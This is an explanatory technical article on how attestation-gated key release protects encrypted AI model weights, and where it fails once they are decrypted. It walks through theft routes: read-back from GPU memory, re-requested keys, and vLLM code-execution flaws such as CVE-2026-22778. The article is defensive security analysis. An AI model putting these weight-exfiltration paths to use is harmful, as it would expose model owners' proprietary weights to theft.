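# What attestation-gated key release cannot protect once model weights are decrypted

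## How does attestation-gated key release work?

Attestation-gated key release, or key gating, is a method for running a secret AI model on a computer that somebody else controls. The model's owner encrypts the model and sends it to that computer without the decryption key. A key service releases the key only if the computer's hardware signs a statement of what software it is running and the owner has approved both the hardware and the software. The computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and from then on the key does nothing to protect the copy in its memory.

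The owner mainly wants to protect the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, uses the word for all the parameters that a model learns in training. In practice, they are a list of numbers, with between hundreds of billions and a few trillion entries for the largest models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. Running a model means doing arithmetic on those numbers and the user's input, so anyone with the list, the model's layout and enough processors can run it.

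An owner who serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model, but can't do any of this to a stolen copy on a thief's own machines. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, says in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief can also remove the guardrails trained into a model by training it a little further. A company can't disable stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password, so the thief can keep using and copying them.

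Keeping the weights on the owner's own machines helps protect them but can lose the owner business. Many business customers want to process their data on computers they control, while AI companies protect their models by keeping them behind a cloud service, according to the introduction to chip maker NVIDIA's design for running models on customers' machines. Encrypted delivery is meant to meet both needs. Dell and SpaceXAI already use NVIDIA's version to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. An owner who rents servers from a cloud company faces a similar problem, because the cloud company's staff control the machines.

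Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or crossing a network, but not while the model runs, because the arithmetic needs the actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data without decrypting it, isn't yet practical at the scale and speed that large models need. So the weights have to exist somewhere in plaintext, or unencrypted form, and the design tries to keep them where the machine's operator can't read them.

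### The protected machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. In the systems discussed here, the TEE is a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, called the guest. The physical server around it, including the operator's software, is called the host, and the design treats the host as hostile.

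On a normal server, the host can see everything its virtual machines do. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never possesses, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains for TDX. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so those need protection too. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU and, on servers with several GPUs, among the GPUs.

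A guest starts from an image, which is the software that the model owner packages to run inside it. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image should contain the program that runs the model, the program that handles attestation, the GPU libraries and a few start-up components, with remote login switched off. The image can't contain the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that outsiders can take an image apart and find any secret in it, and they want the image to be a generic loader that works for many models. The key therefore has to come from outside after the guest has started, and whoever sends it needs a way to check what software has started.

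Measurement supplies part of the answer. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes completely if anyone alters the data at all. AMD's version shows how the hardware builds one up. As the host loads the guest's first contents into memory page by page, a separate security processor on the chip updates a running fingerprint, the launch digest. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the rule:

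new digest = Hash(old digest, page, page metadata)

Each page feeds into every later value, so a host that swaps, drops or reorders a page changes the final digest. The hardware needs to measure only the first layer of software this way. That layer measures the next one before starting it, and so on upwards. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe this arrangement as a cascade in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. RATS is internet engineers' common vocabulary for remote attestation, and protecting a machine-learning model is one of its standard use cases. In NVIDIA's design, changing the bootloader, the kernel, a driver, the program that runs the model or any relevant setting changes the measurements.

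An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that reports the measurements to an outside party. The signing key, called the attestation key, is a secret held in the hardware, and the manufacturer's certificates authenticate it. The outside party compares the reported measurements with its reference values, which are the measurements it has approved. A match shows the owner that the guest started from exactly the approved software, but not whether that software is any good.

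The key management service (KMS) holds the keys, checks attestations against the owner's policy and releases keys. Deployments often split this work among several programs. Trustee, an open-source system that NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes, has one component that communicates with guests and sends them secrets, another that verifies the evidence and a third that stores the reference values. "KMS" here refers to all of these components together.

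### A terabyte behind 32 bytes

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 10<sup>12</sup> bytes of weights, or 1 terabyte (TB). That parameter count is within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic give, and one byte per parameter is a common format for running models. NVIDIA, for example, used it for a 397-billion-parameter model in the tests it reports in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

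The owner encrypts that terabyte with a data key. With AES-256, a standard cipher, the key is 32 bytes (256 bits) long. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, too many to search, so in practice only someone with the key can read the encrypted terabyte.

The KMS could in principle encrypt the weights itself, but such services accept only small inputs. Google's accepts at most 64 KiB per request, according to Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption*, so our terabyte would take about 15 million requests each time a server loaded the model. Owners instead use envelope encryption, which means encrypting one key with another. The owner generates a data key locally and encrypts the weights with it. The KMS then encrypts ("wraps") the data key under a key that never leaves the service. The owner can store the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights because it is encrypted too. An owner may prefer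 to split the weights into chunks, each with its own data key, and wrap all the data keys with a single KMS key, but our example needs only one data key.

So the KMS never handles the terabyte of weights. It only decides whether to unwrap a 32-byte key for the requester.

### One release from start to finish

Before anything runs, the owner encrypts the weights, builds the image and records the measurements that the image should produce. Those measurements go into the KMS as reference values, along with a policy that sets the conditions for releasing the key. The encrypted weights can be kept in the image, on a storage system or on a download server. The choice matters little because the weights are encrypted in every case.

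The operator then starts the guest on a suitable server and assigns GPUs to it. The hardware measures the guest as it loads. At this point the guest can access the terabyte of encrypted weights and the wrapped data key but cannot decrypt either.

To get the data key, the guest must produce an attestation made for this request. The KMS's verifier sends the guest a nonce, a random number that the service never reuses. The guest generates a temporary public-private key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

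The guest also collects evidence from the GPU. NVIDIA builds a unique identity key into each chip at manufacture, and when the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and the measurements of its firmware (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). The GPU then receives a nonce and signs a report containing the nonce and its measurements (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026). The H200 GPU tested in *ENCLAVEX* has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights would need eight of them, and our model therefore needs several such reports.

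The main processor now signs a statement containing the guest's measurements, the nonce and the temporary public key. The statement can also include the GPU evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU report in a free field of Intel's signed statement, so that one signature covers both. Without that shared signature, an operator might try to pair a valid report from one server's processor with a GPU report from another.

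The signed attestation includes a nonce and the guest's public key because all of this traffic passes through the hostile host. The nonce prevents the operator from recording a good attestation today and sending it again next month from a machine running something else. Because the signature also covers the public key, the operator can't forward a genuine attestation with their own key substituted for the guest's and receive the data key.

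The verifier checks the signatures and follows the certificates back to Intel or AMD for the processor and to NVIDIA for the GPU. It also checks that the certificates haven't been revoked and that the nonce is the one it sent. Then it compares the measurements with reference values. The owner supplies the values for the image, and in the procedure that Schambach and colleagues describe, NVIDIA supplies those for the GPU's firmware and driver. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists the grounds for refusal: stale evidence, unexpected firmware or guest measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and an unapproved GPU state. After a refusal, the guest can't decrypt its terabyte of weights.

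If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the guest's temporary public key and sends it back. AWS documents that its KMS normally returns plaintext in response to a decryption request, but when a request from one of its protected machines carries an attestation, the KMS encrypts that plaintext to the public key in the attestation. The host relays the response but can't read it. AWS customers can also set conditions on the attestation's contents in the key's policy and track the requests in a log.

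The guest decrypts the message with its private key to get the 32-byte key. It then decrypts the weights, loads them into the GPUs over the encrypted connection and starts answering users. NVIDIA notes that the whole check typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. The KMS therefore usually takes no further part, even if the model runs for weeks. Some systems, including the one in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, repeat the attestation. A failed repeat can alert the owner or block the next key release, but it can't take back a key the guest already has.

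### Who takes part, and whom the design keeps out

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties. Four are enough to follow the argument if we count the business that supplies the data and the people who type the prompts as one party.

| Party | Controls | Should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, image, conditions for release | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
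| Infrastructure operator | Servers, firmware, storage, network, starting and stopping the guest | Plaintext weights, keys, the guest's decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, policy, the KMS | Control of the host or the guest |
| User | Prompts and other inputs | Plaintext weights, keys, administrative control |

One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, which makes them less separate than they appear in the table. For example, a model owner may run the KMS itself or rent one from the cloud company that operates the servers. The key-release authority needs to be chosen especially carefully, because anyone allowed to change the policy can approve a different machine.

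The design assumes, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, that an attacker may completely control the host, network and storage, either by hacking them or by being employed to run them. Two attacks that such a person could attempt explain most of the design's mechanisms.

Suppose an administrator of the host tries to read the guest's memory while the model is running. On an ordinary server, this takes a standard tool and a few commands. Here, the processor blocks the host's software from reading the guest's memory, and the usual debugging features are off. If the administrator instead starts an image modified to include a copying program, its measurements don't match the reference values, so the guest doesn't receive the data key.

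In the other, someone steals the stored files. Even with the full terabyte and the wrapped data key, they still need either the KMS key, which never leaves the service, or an attestation that the service will accept. This is the strongest part of the design because it rests on well-studied ciphers and applies to every disk, backup and network link that the files cross. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can keep the encrypted files for years and wait for somebody to break into the KMS or find a flaw in the cipher.

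The operator can still switch off the server or refuse to start the guest, and NVIDIA makes no promise about either. NVIDIA also lists attacks that the design doesn't stop, which are more serious for the weights: a malicious image, vulnerable software inside the guest, a compromised administrator of the key service, side channels (signals such as timing that indirectly reveal data) and physical attack.

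## Where are the weights in plaintext after the key is released?

After the KMS releases the data key, software in the guest decrypts the terabyte of stored weights, then encrypts them again to send them to the GPUs over a connection that the host can watch. The GPUs then decrypt them. The weights are therefore in plaintext in the guest's memory and in the GPUs' memory, where they stay for as long as the model runs.

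| Where the weights are | Form | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Disk or download server | Encrypted with the data key | Anyone who has the data key |
| Guest memory | Ciphertext on the memory chips, plaintext to the guest | Guest software with enough privileges |
| Staging buffer between processor and GPU | Encrypted with a session key | The guest and the GPU |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Programs that the guest runs on the GPU, and anyone able to probe inside the chip package |

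### Why the GPU needs plaintext

The arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. If a weight is 3 and the input is 5, the GPU has to get 15. If encryption has turned the stored 3 into 201, multiplying by 5 gives 1,005 instead. The GPU can't convert that to 15 without decrypting the weight, because a good cipher leaves no usable relationship between 3 and 201.

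Homomorphic encryption lets a computer multiply encrypted numbers, and the key holder can then decrypt the product. In the usual schemes, however, an encrypted number takes up far more memory than the original. It also contains random noise that grows with each multiplication, and the computer has to run a slow clean-up step before the noise corrupts the result. A large model does billions of multiplications for every fragment of a word it produces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in June 2025 that inference (running a trained model) therefore requires full decryption. Even a fast scheme would complicate the business arrangement, because if the owner's key encrypts the weights, the answers are encrypted under that key too, and somebody who holds it has to decrypt each one.

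### From the guest to the GPU and back

The guest copies the encrypted file into its own memory and decrypts it there. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the guest writes to the memory chips, using a temporary key unique to that guest. The same engine decrypts the data when the guest reads it back. Someone tapping the wires to the memory chips should get only ciphertext, although researchers have found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's protections. A program inside the guest gets the plaintext weights if it has permission to read the loader's memory.

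The GPU can't access the guest's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that the host can also read. When the guest starts, its GPU driver and the GPU agree on session keys, which are separate from the owner's data key. The guest encrypts a block of weights with a session key and places it in the buffer. The GPU fetches the block, checks that it hasn't been altered, decrypts it and writes the plaintext into a protected region of its own memory. A hostile host that copies everything in the buffer gets the weights only in encrypted form, though Gu and colleagues found that it could read the headers of some control messages.

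*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a faster arrangement for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. With a compatible processor, the hardware encrypts the link and no staging buffer is needed, but the weights are still in plaintext at both ends.

The guest can also read data back from the GPU's protected memory. The GPU encrypts the data with a session key and sends it out, and the guest decrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports about 10 gigabytes per second each way for one GPU. Our terabyte of weights, spread over eight GPUs, is 125 gigabytes on each. At that speed, the guest could read the entire model back into its own memory in about 13 seconds if it used all eight connections at once.

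Erasing the guest's copy of the weights after loading therefore gives the owner little protection against an attacker inside the guest, who can fetch the weights again. The guest also has full privileges to configure the GPU, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later study by Gu's group, treats a compromise of the guest as undermining the GPU's protection too.

### GPU memory is locked but not encrypted

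The GPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU's processor. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, NVIDIA protects HBM only by controlling access to it. Gu and colleagues state that the design doesn't encrypt this memory while the GPU is running.

The access controls are fairly thorough. A firewall stops the host from reading the protected region, which can take up around 90% of the GPU's memory. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used protected memory, the hardware blocks it from accessing anything outside that memory, and the copy engine encrypts whatever leaves. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the hardware debugging port. It also disables the performance counters because the counters could reveal something about the work in progress. Before another customer can use the GPU, a reset locks the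 memory until the GPU has wiped it.

Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by acting as a hostile host. Their program tried to read the whole 16-megabyte space through which a host normally reaches an H100's control registers, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields, and nearly all the others returned zero. This is good evidence that the firewall hides most of the controls, but it doesn't show whether the remaining fields are harmless. The researchers couldn't establish what those fields do because NVIDIA doesn't publish the specifications, and they asked the company to explain them.

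One reason the GPU's memory (HBM) isn't encrypted as well is that NVIDIA chose to defend against only some physical attacks. Its stated goal in the 2023 white paper on Hopper was to defeat interposers, devices plugged in between two components to record the traffic. An interposer works on the connection between processor and GPU, or on ordinary memory modules, but not on HBM, because the wires run inside the package. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections while the chip was running, and NVIDIA put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* gives the engineering argument for this: the package has many layers and very dense wiring, so an attempt has a high chance of destroying the chip. That seems plausible for most thieves, but it's an assumption of the threat model rather than an experimental result.

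The other reason is speed. The GPU reads weights from HBM every time it runs the model, and Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* that encrypting every access would slow it too much. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for protected accelerators (GPUs and other chips for heavy computation). They found that many lack memory encryption and so can't resist physical attacks, and that existing encryption schemes have significant overheads.

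Anyone who got a raw copy of HBM could probably use it. Jain and colleagues point out that standard serving software stores weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, so someone could work out the model's layers from the raw bytes.

### Do newer GPUs encrypt it?

Blackwell data-centre GPUs, such as the B200, do not appear to encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Jain and colleagues say that neither Hopper nor Blackwell does. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, describe encryption on the links into and out of a Blackwell GPU but none for HBM. They also treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

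NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a GPU with memory chips outside the package, encrypts its traffic to those chips. The entry for the B200 contains no such statement. This fits the reasoning about Hopper that NVIDIA encrypts the wires somebody could tap and relies on the package to protect the others. The RTX PRO 6000 also shows that a GPU can encrypt its memory traffic, at least with memory slower than HBM.

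Two statements could lead a reader to conclude that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory, but neither shows that it does. The introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too, but the study measured speed and explicitly took the security properties as given. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories". NVIDIA used almost the same phrase in 2023 about Hopper, where HBM is not encrypted, so the phrase can't settle the matter for Blackwell.

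In NVIDIA's protected mode, Blackwell does encrypt the traffic between GPUs over NVLink, the fast connection among them. Hopper doesn't, so our example model on eight H200s would send it unencrypted. This traffic is mainly intermediate results rather than weights, but it's still confidential.

NVIDIA says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack containing 72 of its newest-generation Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, is in full production. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus (the connections that carry data between chips) across all of those GPUs and CPUs. StorageReview more specifically describes the buses as encrypted "in transit". Neither statement covers data stored in HBM. In its article on the Rubin GPU's architecture, NVIDIA promises protection for data "at rest, in transit, and in use", but it doesn't mention encryption when it describes the memory.

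Rubin's HBM can deliver up to 22 terabytes per second, around 2,000 times the speed of the encrypted link measured on Blackwell. Encrypting all of it would be difficult, and NVIDIA would presumably advertise having done so. An owner should assume that the weights are in plaintext in this memory unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

### A release can't be taken back

Loading the example model might take about 15 minutes. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a network connection of 10 gigabits per second. One processor core could decrypt it in a little over a minute at the top speed that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives for the cipher. Sending it to eight GPUs at once takes about another 13 seconds. After that, the weights stay in HBM for the life of the service, as Jain and colleagues note, and they never change. If the server runs for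 four weeks, loading takes about 0.04% of that time.

Suppose that on the third day the owner learns of a serious flaw in the approved image. The owner removes the image's measurement from the reference values and disables the key in the KMS. After that, no new guest started from that image can get the data key. The running guest is unaffected because it already has the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This is possible because a running model doesn't depend on the KMS.

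Re-encrypting the stored file with a new data key doesn't protect the decrypted copy in memory. The weights stay the same, so anyone who has taken them can keep using them.

An attacker in the guest could smuggle out the data key far more easily than the terabyte of weights, because the key is only 32 bytes. Owners tend to store the encrypted file with less care than the key, since the encryption is supposed to protect it. Anyone who has both can decrypt the model on any computer, without attestation. Replacing the data key and deleting the old encrypted file protects the owner only if nobody has already copied that file.

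Shutting down the guest removes the plaintext from the machine, but it doesn't erase copies that have already left. On shutdown, the hardware destroys the temporary keys for the guest's memory and the GPU link, and the GPU wipes its own memory before anyone else can use it. However, the operator controls the shutdown, and the owner may no longer trust the operator. The owner could build an image that erases the weights unless it gets fresh permission every hour. That would work against an operator who only refuses to cooperate, but an attacker who controls the software in the guest can remove the timer or copy the weights before it runs out.

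### What does an attestation show an hour later?

The launch measurement describes the software that the hardware loaded when the guest started. Say a guest starts from an approved image at nine o'clock and receives the data key. At ten, an attacker sends the model-serving program a malformed request that exploits a bug, and the program begins to run the attacker's instructions. If the owner demands a new attestation at eleven, the hardware will sign the same measurement as before, which is still correct because nothing about the launch has changed.

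Repeating the attestation is still worth doing, and NVIDIA's release notes recommend it. With a new nonce, the owner can confirm that a guest with that launch measurement is still running on genuine hardware. The owner can also check whether the manufacturer has since revoked a certificate or whether the GPU's firmware version is no longer acceptable. These checks do not inspect the program's current memory.

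Run-time measurement goes some way towards filling that gap. Intel's TDX, for example, has registers that the guest can add to while it runs. Before the guest's operating system starts a new program, it can hash the program and update a register in much the same way as the launch digest:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the new program)

Nobody can set the register back to an earlier value without restarting the guest. If an attacker breaks in and then starts a separate program to copy the weights, the operating system records the program before it runs, and the next attestation contains a value that the owner doesn't recognise. To interpret the value, the owner needs a log of what the guest started. The image must also be fairly strict, since a server that starts new programs all day would keep changing the value.

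The method depends on the operating system measuring code before it runs. An attacker who makes the approved serving program misbehave from within may never start anything new, which would leave nothing to record. An attacker who takes over the operating system can't erase earlier entries but can stop it from adding more. Hourly attestation also leaves enough time between checks to read the model out of the GPUs more than 250 times at the speeds above, although getting it off the server would take longer.

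### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges most of these limits. Its promise to keep infrastructure staff away from the weights covers only access "through normal platform control". The exclusions it lists concern the customer as well as the model owner, so they don't all threaten the weights in the same way. An application that logs users' data mainly exposes the customer's prompts. A malicious image from the model provider can harm the owner as well as the customer, because an owner whose build system has been hacked can unknowingly approve such an image, and the KMS will then give it the data key. Vulnerable inference code can let an outsider reach the plaintext in the guest and, through the guest, in HBM. A compromised administrator can approve a machine that should never have received the key. Side channels and physical attacks don't require the attacker to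 get into the guest.

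## What if an attacker takes over the software inside?

A guest that serves a model has to accept text, images and video from strangers, and the software that reads this input has bugs. An attacker who exploits the right bug can make the approved program run the attacker's own instructions. Key gating can't prevent this. The KMS has already released the key, and later attestations still match because the guest is still running the approved program, which had the bug when it was approved.

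Memory encryption doesn't help either, because it isolates the guest from the outside world but doesn't isolate programs inside the guest from each other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents this kind of isolation as a promising way to protect weights from attackers who have broken into the servers. That holds for an attacker who has broken into the host, but one who has broken into the guest reads memory with the guest's own access. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that an attacker running code in a confidential virtual machine can change anything there that has no further protection.

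The isolation can even help the intruder. On an ordinary server, the cloud company can look for malware by inspecting a virtual machine's memory from outside, but the hardware blocks this for a confidential guest. In *RealmEye*, Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that an intruder who controls the guest's operating system could therefore hide their programs and copy out the weights without the owner noticing.

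### A flaw in vLLM

vLLM is an open-source inference engine, the program that loads a model and runs it on users' requests. A flaw in it called CVE-2026-22778 became public on 2 February 2026. It affects versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1, according to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs neither an account nor a mistake by a user.

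The attack combines two bugs. The first reveals where the program keeps its data. Operating systems normally place this data at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which addresses to target. When vLLM received an invalid image, its image library produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM sent the message back to the user. NVD estimates that this cut the number of guesses an attacker might need from 4 billion to about 8.

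The second bug was in a video library's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format. A malformed file could make the decoder write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The neighbouring memory can contain values that determine which instructions the program runs next, so overwriting them can give an attacker control. A request that directs vLLM to a malicious video could therefore let the attacker run commands on the server.

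The vulnerability affects only servers running a model that accepts video, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). Requiring an API key (a password for programs) doesn't protect them, because vLLM doesn't check the key on every path that accepts requests. vLLM's *Security* guide still lists several such paths and recommends blocking them with a gateway in front of the server.

### The same flaw in an attested guest

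The public records of this flaw don't mention any theft of weights. The day after publication, MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) listed no known exploitation but rated the attack as automatable. What the flaw would allow inside an attested guest is inferred from how the flaw and the guest work.

Suppose our one-terabyte model accepts video and the owner approved an image containing vLLM 0.14.0. The guest starts, passes attestation, gets the data key and loads the weights onto eight GPUs. The attacker then sends the malicious request the same way any customer sends a request. If customers encrypt their requests all the way to the guest, even an honest operator can't inspect this one and block it.

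The attacker's code would start in the process that handles requests. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* says this process also loads images and video, while a separate worker process for each GPU loads the weights. Our server would have ten processes: one for requests, one for scheduling and eight workers. The attacker could immediately read other customers' prompts and answers as they passed through the request process, but the weights would be in the workers.

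That may not delay the attacker for long. vLLM's developers split the program into processes to separate its functions and make it faster, and they don't describe the split as a security barrier. If all ten processes run under one user account, the operating system may let the request process read the workers' memory or open the same decrypted files. Otherwise, the attacker could look for a second bug, in the operating system, to take control of the whole guest. They could then read the weights back from the GPUs in about 13 seconds at the speeds given earlier. Sending a terabyte out over the network would take longer, and limits on outgoing data might slow or stop it.

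An attacker who controls the whole guest could also request the data key again, even if the loader had erased its copy. They would request an attestation containing their own public key, and the KMS would release the data key because the launch measurement would match. An owner can prevent this with the run-time registers described earlier. As soon as the loader has the key, it adds a register entry that the attacker can't erase, and the KMS refuses to release the key to any guest whose register contains that entry. This protects the 32-byte key but not the weights already in memory.

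### Code that arrives with the model

The files of a published model can include Python code as well as weights. Running a stranger's code is risky, so vLLM has a setting that forbids it. In versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0, two of vLLM's own files allowed the code despite this setting, according to NVD's entry of 26 March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) identifies the affected model families as NemotronVL and KimiK25. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes the same defect under another number and rates it 8.8, slightly lower than the video flaw because somebody has to load the malicious model first.

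Installing version 0.14.1 in February would have fixed the video flaw but not this one. Attestation could even have misled the owner, because the guest's measured settings could have shown that outside code was forbidden while the measured program ignored that setting.

The launch measurement also may not cover the model's files, because the guest may download them after it starts. With the generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, two guests with identical measurements could load different files and run different code. The risk is small for an owner who loads only their own files, encrypted in a way that reveals tampering. It is greater for an owner who builds on somebody else's model or whose loader fetches missing parts from a public website. Red Hat advises loading only trusted models and restricting access to outside repositories. The image could also contain a hash of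 every file it may load. The measurement would then cover those files, but each model would need a new image.

A third vLLM flaw, which NVD published on 22 June, depended on how the server was started. Before version 0.22.0, one safety check on model files was a Python assertion, which Python skips in optimised mode, so a malicious model could run its own code on a server started in that mode. Attestation therefore needs to measure the start-up options as well as the program. Other engines have similar problems. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a code-execution flaw in SGLang, another open-source engine, involving the conversation-formatting templates that model files supply.

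### Other ways into the guest

| Software in the guest | Source of its input | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Media and text parsers | Users | A malformed file takes over the program |
| Inference engine | Users | One user's data leaks into another's answer |
| Model loader | Supplier of the model files | Hidden code runs during loading |
| KMS and network clients | Servers reached through the host | A malformed reply takes over the client |
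| Operating system and drivers | Host | False device data or unexpected interrupts |

Some parsers read the model's own output. For example, when the generated text includes a request to use an outside tool, the engine has to extract it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 code-execution flaw in one of vLLM's parsers for these requests. Users influence the model's output, so checking only their input wouldn't cover this case.

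In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that valid requests can trigger. They sent vLLM and SGLang many combinations of overlapping requests in eight-hour campaigns and found 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers confirmed. In one, a request made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first piece of an answer. The failures they describe are contaminated answers, slowdowns and crashes, so the study is evidence that these engines contain many undiscovered bugs, but not that those bugs expose weights.

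*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software connected with language models and found no type of programming error unique to such software. Code injection was the most common error, with 24 occurrences. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation, in which unpacking stored data can run code hidden in it, occurred 22 times each.

The host can also send input to the guest because it carries all of the guest's network and disk traffic. *Aster* (2024) describes how encryption can reduce the host to a relay for virtual machines on Arm processors. But the guest has to process some messages before it can tell whether they are genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker on the host could pose as a server and send malformed replies to the guest's KMS client, or to the software that looks up network addresses or sets up encrypted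 connections. If the guest failed to check certificates properly, the attacker could intercept and manipulate its communication with the KMS.

The host can also send interrupts, which are signals that make the guest pause and run code called a handler. Operating systems were written to assume that the host sends these honestly. Two attacks from 2024 exploit this assumption. *Heckler* broke confidential virtual machines with malicious interrupts, and *WeSee* broke AMD's SEV-SNP with a signal normally used when a guest needs the host's help. Intel, AMD and Linux developers worked on patches after *Heckler*. Such patches help an owner only if the approved image and the server's firmware include them.

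vLLM's own security advice assumes a friendlier environment than this. When one model runs across several servers, the traffic between them is insecure by default, and vLLM's guide recommends an isolated network. In key gating, the suspected attacker may run that network, so the guests need encrypted and authenticated connections to one another. The guide also warns that vLLM loads its cache files without checking them and that some can contain code. It advises against keeping them on untrusted storage, which in this design includes every disk the host provides. An owner therefore has to keep the cache in the guest's protected memory or on an encrypted disk that detects tampering.

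### Removing and confining software

An attacker can't exploit code that isn't in the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the loader needs and auditing those. A text-only service could avoid the video flaw by using a model without video input. A service that needs video can reduce the number of decoders. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes images for its Dynamo serving system that contain no software video decoder. The GPU's built-in decoder handles two common formats, and the system rejects all media unless the operator turns media input on. This removes a lot of vulnerable code, but the hardware decoder could also have flaws, and the owner can't remove the inference engine.

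The next option is to sandbox the remaining software, restricting what a program can do if an attacker takes it over. *Cabin* (2024) uses privilege levels built into AMD's processors to confine untrusted programs within a confidential virtual machine. It still relies on the guest's operating system being secure, so an attacker who finds a bug there may escape. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that most such designs depend on one manufacturer's features, and Intel's TDX lacks AMD's privilege levels. They also note that NVIDIA's drivers for protected GPUs need an operating-system kernel, which limits how small the trusted software can be.

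Sandboxing can't hide the weights from the part of the engine that runs the model, because that part needs them for every request. Sandboxing can still deny it access to the network, the data key and the attestation device, so an attacker who takes it over would need another flaw to send anything out.

Separating the parsers from the weights should help more. The request process could run under its own account or in its own container, with no access to the GPUs or the model files, and pass only checked data to the workers. A stricter design would run the request process in a separate guest whose measurement doesn't qualify it to receive the key. An attacker who took over the video decoder would then get customers' videos and prompts, but would still have to attack the workers through a narrow connection to reach the weights.

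Current serving software doesn't always make that easy. NVIDIA's Dynamo can send images to a separate process that converts them into numbers for the language model, but video still goes to the worker that runs the language model, so this separation wouldn't keep a malicious video away from the weights. The stricter design is also slower and uses more memory because the parts have to exchange large amounts of media data. The workers can still have bugs in how they read that data.

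Better monitoring could catch an intruder. Qu and colleagues' RealmEye monitor runs in a trusted layer below the guest on Arm processors, where neither the host nor the guest can alter it. It chooses its own inspection times, so a hostile host can't warn the intruder. In a simulator, it detected a real piece of malware that hides inside the operating system. But RealmEye looks for changes to the operating system, and an attacker who stays inside the inference engine might not make any.

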